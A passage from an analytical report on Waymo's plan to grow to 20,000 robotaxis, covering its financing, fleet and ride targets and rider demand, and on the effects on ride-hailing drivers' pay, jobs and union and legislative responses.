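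That comparison makes the loan look worse than it is, because Waymo is borrowing for cars that are not yet on the road. If it reached 20,000 cars with 18 rides a day each, the same margin would come to about $2 a ride. But 5.25 points is a high margin for a company that Alphabet controls. It suggests the lenders judged Waymo on its own finances and did not count on Alphabet to repay them. They were still willing to lend well over $1 billion more than Waymo first asked for.

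A lack of money is unlikely to stop Waymo from reaching 20,000 cars. Another 16,000 Ojais at $111,450 each would cost about $1.8 billion, a little more than a third of the loan. The $21 billion that Waymo raised in 2026 would cover the segment's losses for about ten quarters at the latest rate.

### The targets for the end of 2026

Waymo's own target, from November 2025, was a million rides a week by the end of 2026. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo planned to use some of the loan to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who also gave a target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Waymo did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the plan, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

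The two targets for 2026 are consistent. At 18 rides a day per car, 8,000 cars would give almost exactly a million rides a week. With 4,500 cars, each would have to give about 32 rides a day, well above even the California average.

Waymo's recall filings give the best measure of progress. They covered 3,871 cars in June and 4,488 on November 19, a gain of 617 in just over five months, or about 27 a week. Waymo would have had to add about 585 a week from then on to reach 8,000 by December 31.

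A shortage of minivans doesn't explain the gap, since only about 300 of the more than 3,200 that Zeekr had shipped by the end of July were carrying passengers in August. If shipments continue at this year's pace of about 370 a month, about 5,000 minivans will have arrived by the end of December. With the 3,700 I-Paces Waymo still had in August, that would make about 8,700 cars.

Waymo may therefore own 8,000 vehicles by the end of the year and still have far fewer on the road. The reported target doesn't define a "fleet", so the company could claim to have reached it by counting minivans in storage, though passengers would notice no difference. The slow step has been getting vehicles from the port to their first paid ride.

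The ride target is equally far off. Weekly rides were still just over half a million in November, and Waymo's cars had just stopped using freeways for the second time in 2026. A 13% drop, like California's over the summer, would put the national total below half a million again.

### Building 20,000 cars by the end of 2027

From mid-November 2026, Waymo has about 13 months to add 15,500 cars. That is nearly 1,160 a month, and it added fewer than 120 a month between June and November. It would also have to replace any I-Paces it retires, and some I-Paces are already several years old.

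At the recent pace of imports, Zeekr would have shipped about 9,500 minivans by the end of 2027. Together with all the I-Paces, that makes about 13,200 cars, roughly 6,800 short of 20,000. Waymo could close the gap by more than doubling its imports, but it would then depend even more on a vehicle that the US government could ban or make more expensive. Otherwise it needs Hyundai, which recently said it planned to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, as Stumpf reported. Hyundai has the capacity to build that many, but in July Waymo was still testing the Ioniq 5 with specialists on board.

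The plant in Mesa would have to equip almost 14,000 cars a year. Waymo has said it is working towards tens of thousands, but the fleet's growth so far does not suggest that the plant is running at close to 14,000 a year.

A larger fleet also needs more staff and power. At one remote agent for every 43 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 agents on duty at any time, which would take nearly 2,000 full-time staff. If each car drove 170 miles a day, the fleet would use more than 1,100 megawatt-hours of electricity daily. Waymo would need enough chargers to supply that electricity in cities where it may not yet have found a depot.

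### Whether riders would fill them

At 18 rides a day each, 20,000 cars would provide about 2.5 million rides a week. That is almost five times the September level but only about 5% of a rough estimate of Uber and Lyft's national total, so the market is large enough. Reaching that share in 15 months would be difficult. Waymo took about a year to double from 250,000 to 500,000 rides a week, and doubling every year would bring it to only about 1.3 million a week by the end of 2027.

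If 20,000 cars shared 1.3 million rides a week, each would give about nine rides a day. A ride would then cost Waymo about $17 on the assumptions in the running-cost table, leaving only about $3 of a $20 fare for research or interest. Waymo would do better with 10,000 busy cars than with 20,000 underused ones, unless the extra cars attracted riders by shortening waits.

California's recent record is a reason for caution. Rides there in September were up 50% from a year earlier, well short of doubling, and the rise in empty miles may mean the fleet has already outgrown demand.

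Some evidence suggests that Waymo can create new demand. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared the emailed receipts of 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in late 2025 with those of 9,493 who never did, all in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the new Waymo users' total trips on Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the other customers' trips fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Both groups cut their Uber trips by about 13% to 14%.

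On that evidence, Waymo added rides for these customers rather than just replacing Uber. But they chose to try Waymo, and people who were about to travel more had more reason to try it. They had also been taking 72% more Uber trips than the comparison group before they tried Waymo. To fill 20,000 cars, Waymo would have to attract many people who rarely take taxis.

Waymo can also look for riders in new places. The expansion it announced in late October amounted to roughly 15% of its existing territory. New territory brings in new customers but tends to spread the cars more thinly at first. The other option is to lower fares. If each car gave 24 rides a day, the running cost of about $7 a ride would leave room for a large cut. At nine rides a day there would be almost no room, so Waymo would have to lose money on each ride until demand caught up with the fleet.

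Waymo looks more likely to have 10,000 to 13,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027 than 20,000. It could reach 13,000 by keeping its current I-Paces and importing minivans at the recent rate, but it would have to equip and deploy the minivans several times faster than it did in 2026.

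## Effects on taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Half a million Waymo rides a week is about as much work as 8,000 full-time ride-hailing drivers do. Drivers have lost less work than that, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the lost trips are spread across a much larger workforce. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, about 15% of the money people spend on app-booked rides goes to Waymo. Human drivers' hourly pay fell in all three cities between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Later figures are mixed, and none of the comparisons separates Waymo's effect from other changes.

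### How robotaxis can change driving work

If passengers book a Waymo instead of an Uber, Uber drivers wait longer for their next request, so they earn less per hour even if each trip pays the same. Competition can also push fares down, but this reduces drivers' pay only if Uber and Lyft pass the cut on to them instead of taking a smaller share of the fare.

Drivers may also gain. Someone who sells a car because Waymo is available may take an Uber to places Waymo doesn't serve. A robotaxi service also needs cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, though the people who get those jobs may not be the drivers who lost trips.

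| Effect | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Fewer trips for drivers | Human-driven trips per hour, inside and outside the service area, before and after Waymo opens |
| Lower fares | Fares and driver pay for trips of the same length |
| New riders | All journeys by the same people, including those by bus, on foot and in their own cars |
| Other jobs | Staff numbers, hours and wages at Waymo and its contractors |

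Researchers would also need to know how many people are driving, because pay per driver falls when more drivers share the same trips, with or without Waymo. Darth Sahara (2026) noted in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* that public data don't cover drivers' trips, hours, time with passengers and net hourly earnings for the same cities and service areas.

### Waymo's share in three cities

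The same article relays estimates by YipitData, first reported by Business Insider, of Waymo's share of gross bookings, the total that customers pay for rides:

| City | June 2026 | High in recent months |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 15% | 16% |
| Los Angeles | 15% | 17% |
| Phoenix | 16% | 19% |

Waymo halted freeway driving in June, which may explain why its share of spending was below the recent high in all three cities. Its share of trips is probably a little lower, because its rides cost more. At the previous winter's Bay Area fares, 15% of spending would be about 13% of trips.

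YipitData's earlier figure for San Francisco was much higher, at 27%, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Waymo has since enlarged its service area, so the two percentages cover different territory, and the lower figure doesn't mean passengers went back to Uber.

Independent card-payment data in Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) put Waymo at about 1% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending two years after its launch there, and at more than 14% in the first two weeks of January 2025. Between the end of 2023 and January 2025, Uber's share fell from 63% to less than 55%, and Lyft's from 35% to 31%. By October 2025, more people in the city were ordering Waymos than Lyfts, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025).

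In a survey of Los Angeles County by USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the University of Southern California, only 5% of residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, while 28% had used a ride-hailing service with a driver. Many of those surveyed live outside Waymo's service area.

A falling share also doesn't prove that drivers have lost money. If total spending on rides grew by 18% while Waymo's share rose from zero to 15%, the remaining 85% would be worth about as much as the whole market was before.

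### New riders or lost trips

More cars on the road can attract more passengers. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) used a natural experiment at Lyft and found that when drivers' activity increased, riders opened the app more often and completed a larger share of the rides they requested. Most of this extra demand was in a few very busy areas.

Waymo's cars could have a similar effect, but drivers would get less of the benefit. At Lyft, the new demand appeared in the app drivers used, but most of Waymo's passengers book in its own app, where no human driver can take the trip. The Lyft study's preliminary results also indicate that a larger ride-hailing operation produces more rides for the same effort. If the reverse is also true, an Uber driver could complete fewer trips an hour as riders and other drivers leave.

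The best direct evidence on new riders is still the YipitData comparison, in which Uber customers who started using Waymo cut their Uber trips by almost the same percentage as those who didn't. If the small difference is treated as Waymo's effect, Uber lost about one trip in six months for every nine people who adopted Waymo. That is too small to be a credible estimate for the whole market, because the adopters might have taken more Uber trips than before if Waymo hadn't been available.

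### Drivers' pay and hours

Most of the evidence on pay comes from Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their earnings. Its data cover ride-hailing, so they leave out most taxi drivers. The hourly pay figures below appeared in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. The fee rates, meaning the percentage of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps, come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*:

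| | Change in hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Change in platform fee rate, second quarter 2024 to second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | – | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +6.9% |

Drivers' hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities with data while it rose slightly nationwide, as would be expected if Waymo were taking trips from them. But pay fell further in Austin, where Waymo had only been open to the public since March 2025, than in Los Angeles or Phoenix, where the service was older and larger, so something else must have contributed, at least in Austin.

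A longer comparison, from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, gave similar results. Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that gross hourly pay fell in three of five robotaxi cities while it rose nationwide. Trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in the five cities as nationwide, so about half of the decline there may have had other causes.

#### The better figures from San Francisco

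According to Gridwise, the median price that riders paid in San Francisco in the second quarter of 2026 was $16.95, the same as two years earlier, but the platform's median fee had dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five robotaxi cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18, for a net gain of $0.70 a trip.

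Uber and Lyft may have lowered their fees to keep prices competitive and drivers on the road, absorbing much of the cost of competing with Waymo. But a change in insurance costs or local rules could also have lowered the fees. Gridwise compares whole markets and says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors.

Quarterly earnings can also rise while hourly pay falls, if drivers work longer. If San Francisco's hourly pay had stayed 6.9% below its 2024 level, a driver would have needed about 25% more hours to earn 16% more. Higher bonuses make it more likely that hourly pay had at least partly recovered. Average earnings may also have risen because low earners stopped driving.

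#### Los Angeles

Drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in October in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The platform fee rate there barely fell, so drivers got little of the relief that San Francisco's drivers did. This contrast suggests that drivers' incomes may depend on how much of the pressure Uber and Lyft absorb, but two cities aren't enough to establish that. Lower total earnings also don't show whether drivers couldn't find trips or chose to work fewer hours.

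Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was more positive in May, saying that driver earnings were higher in places with robotaxis and that more drivers were joining (Jain, 2026, *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*). His claim about earnings doesn't contradict the 2025 figures, because earnings in San Francisco can have fallen since Waymo arrived and still be higher than elsewhere. If more drivers are joining, there is more competition for trips, which could by itself lower hourly pay.

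#### A better test

Researchers could learn more from Waymo's service interruptions. Waymo suspended service in June 2025 during protests in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and Donnelly attributed that month's sharp drop in California rides to the suspension. If Waymo takes trips from drivers, drivers inside the service area should have completed more trips per hour while the cars were off the road. Protests also change where people go, so Waymo's 2026 freeway halt would be a better test. During that halt, drivers should have gained most on the longer trips that Waymo's cars could no longer do quickly.

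### How much driving half a million rides represents

American ride-hailing drivers grossed $24.41 per working hour and $15.78 per trip in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise. That works out to about 1.55 trips an hour, or 62 in a 40-hour week. At that rate, half a million rides a week would take about 8,100 full-time drivers.

A single driver's record gives a higher number. Oscar Cordero, who works full-time for Uber and Lyft in Los Angeles, had given 15,000 rides in nine years, KQED reported. (A photo caption has 15,000 miles, which would be less than five miles a day.) That is about 32 rides a week, including any weeks off:

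| Assumption | Trips per driver per week | Full-time drivers for 500,000 rides |
|---|---|---|
| Cordero's average over nine years | 32 | 15,600 |
| National pay figures, 40 hours | 62 | 8,100 |
| Two trips an hour, 40 hours | 80 | 6,250 |

The middle row is the best estimate, though trips in dense cities are often shorter than average, which would move it towards the bottom row. At $15.78 a trip, drivers would have earned about $410 million a year for the same rides, before paying for their cars and fuel.

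The calculation assumes that every Waymo ride replaces one with a human driver, so these figures are not counts of lost jobs. If only half did, the middle estimate would fall to about 4,000. Many drivers also work part-time. If each worked 15 hours a week, about 21,500 people would share the work in the middle estimate, and most would be more likely to lose a few trips than to stop driving.

If Waymo had 13,000 cars at the end of 2027, each as busy as today's, they would do the work of about 26,000 full-time drivers. Mark Giarelli, a Morningstar analyst, expects robotaxis to provide roughly half of ride-hailing trips in the United States and Canada within ten years, according to KQED.

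### Jobs at depots and remote centres

Waymo does not say how many jobs its service creates. With one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars, a fleet of 4,000 needs an estimated 390 full-time agents, about half of them in the Philippines.

Depot work probably employs more people than remote assistance. If each car needed one to two hours of cleaning, charging and inspection a day, 4,000 cars would provide 700 to 1,400 full-time jobs. Adding the remote agents brings the total to about 1,100 to 1,800 jobs, far fewer than the 8,100 drivers in the middle estimate. Even with the 1.5 workers per car that Cruise once needed, a fleet of 4,000 would have only 6,000 workers. These figures leave out engineers, test drivers and the workers who fit the sensors in Arizona.

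Many depot workers work for contractors or for Waymo's partners, such as Uber and Lyft. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* names Moove, Vay and Avis among the companies that finance, maintain and operate robotaxi fleets. Waymo doesn't publish pay for these jobs, so it is hard to tell whether drivers who take them are better off.

In August, Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former Lyft drivers were already cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars. The headline's contemptuous tone is unfair to these workers, since a depot job may offer steadier hours than driving. But there are too few depot jobs to replace the driving jobs.

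Robotaxis also change where fare money goes. Quartz points out that an Uber driver in Phoenix pays rent, eats and has the car serviced there. Depot workers also spend their wages locally, but remote agents in Manila's time zone do not, and nobody earns a driver's share of the fare.

### What drivers, companies and economists want

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union reports lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo opened there in June 2025. According to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026), the union has no systematic data, only complaints and screenshots of earnings from a group chat. In August the union proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining. It also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the city's airport, long a reliable source of work for drivers.

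The fee would raise only $400,000 to $1.1 million a year if Atlanta's roughly 200 cars each gave 11 to 15 rides a day. At $5,000 a person, that would be enough to retrain 80 to 220 drivers. An airport ban would protect more of drivers' income right away, but passengers would have less choice.

Atlanta drivers rallied in July and circulated a petition for regulation, 95.5 WSB reported in *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). In October, drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Waymo has no public service. Several groups warned the city's Transportation Committee about safety and lost income, according to Petersen's *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (2026).

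#### Uber and Lyft

Uber supports part of the drivers' cause for commercial reasons. It wants states and cities to require a "hybrid network", in which any company offering robotaxis must also offer human drivers. Uber already has such a network and Waymo doesn't. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Uber's lobbyists in New Jersey proposed that human drivers handle at least 85% of an operator's rides for three years.

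Under that rule, an operator providing 500,000 robotaxi rides a week would also have to provide about 2.8 million with human drivers. Waymo could hardly do that without Uber or Lyft. Waymo argues that hybrid rules are unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities. That shows the two can coexist, but it doesn't show how robotaxis affect drivers' pay.

Manny Pastreich, president of 32BJ SEIU, a service workers' union based in New York, said Uber's pressure had helped delay robotaxis but that the union wasn't counting on it to last. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Uber has also put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies. It is now courting taxi companies, although one early employee recalled in *Uber's About-Face* (Steinhorn, 2026) that Uber's first staff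 were united in hating them.

Robotaxis accounted for less than 0.5% of Uber's trips in August. Uber and Waymo plan to end their exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta by early 2028, The Rideshare Guy reported, which may change the competition drivers face there. As long as Uber matches passengers with rides, it can decide which trips go to its drivers. It would lose that control over the trips of passengers who switched to a separate Waymo app.

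Lyft earns money both from drivers' trips and, in Nashville, from looking after the Waymo cars that compete with those drivers.

#### Economists

Researchers disagree more about the size of the change than about its direction. Darth Sahara reports that Gad Allon, a professor at the Wharton business school, and Katie Wells of the AI Now Institute both see driving work becoming automated, but say more detailed data is needed to measure the present effect and identify who bears it.

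UCLA Anderson Review describes theoretical research suggesting that adding robotaxis to a ride-hailing fleet may benefit drivers, depending on how the company assigns trips. Drivers don't control these assignments, but they could gain if the company sent robotaxis on the trips that pay badly, and lose if it gave robotaxis the best ones.

Human drivers also have some commercial protection for now. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) reports University of Maryland research that found platforms such as Uber and Lyft remain more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators. Uber doesn't have to buy cars to meet demand on a busy Saturday night, but part of that advantage comes from leaving drivers to pay for their own.

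### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The Teamsters, a large American union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, want a human operator in every automated vehicle and more power for local communities to set rules. Requiring an operator would rule out robotaxis. In May 2026 a spokesperson promised to "do everything in our power to block" bills that do not include both conditions.

In at least eight states, including New York, labour groups had by then blocked proposals that would have helped self-driving companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). The Teamsters helped defeat such bills that year in states including Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. The union was also opposing a pilot project in Illinois.

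Unions have found it harder to get their own requirements into law. In California, more than 90% of legislators voted in 2023 for a bill requiring human operators in heavy automated trucks, according to the Teamsters (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed another version in 2024. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reported in August 2026 that the state had since adopted rules letting companies apply to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks, and that the Teamsters were suing the DMV over them.

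Colorado's legislature took up a similar measure in 2026 that would require someone with a commercial driving licence to ride in an automated commercial vehicle, monitor it and intervene if necessary (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026). Fines would start at $1,000. Commercial licences are mainly for heavy trucks and large buses, so this measure would protect truck drivers but do little for someone who drives for Uber.

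Another California bill would require remote assistants for commercial self-driving vehicles to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence, according to a State Senate analysis. For passenger services, it would also regulate the ratio of remote assistants to cars. If it passed, Waymo's agents in the Philippines could no longer help its California cars. That would bring some of those jobs to the United States, but probably no more than about 200 at the current fleet size.
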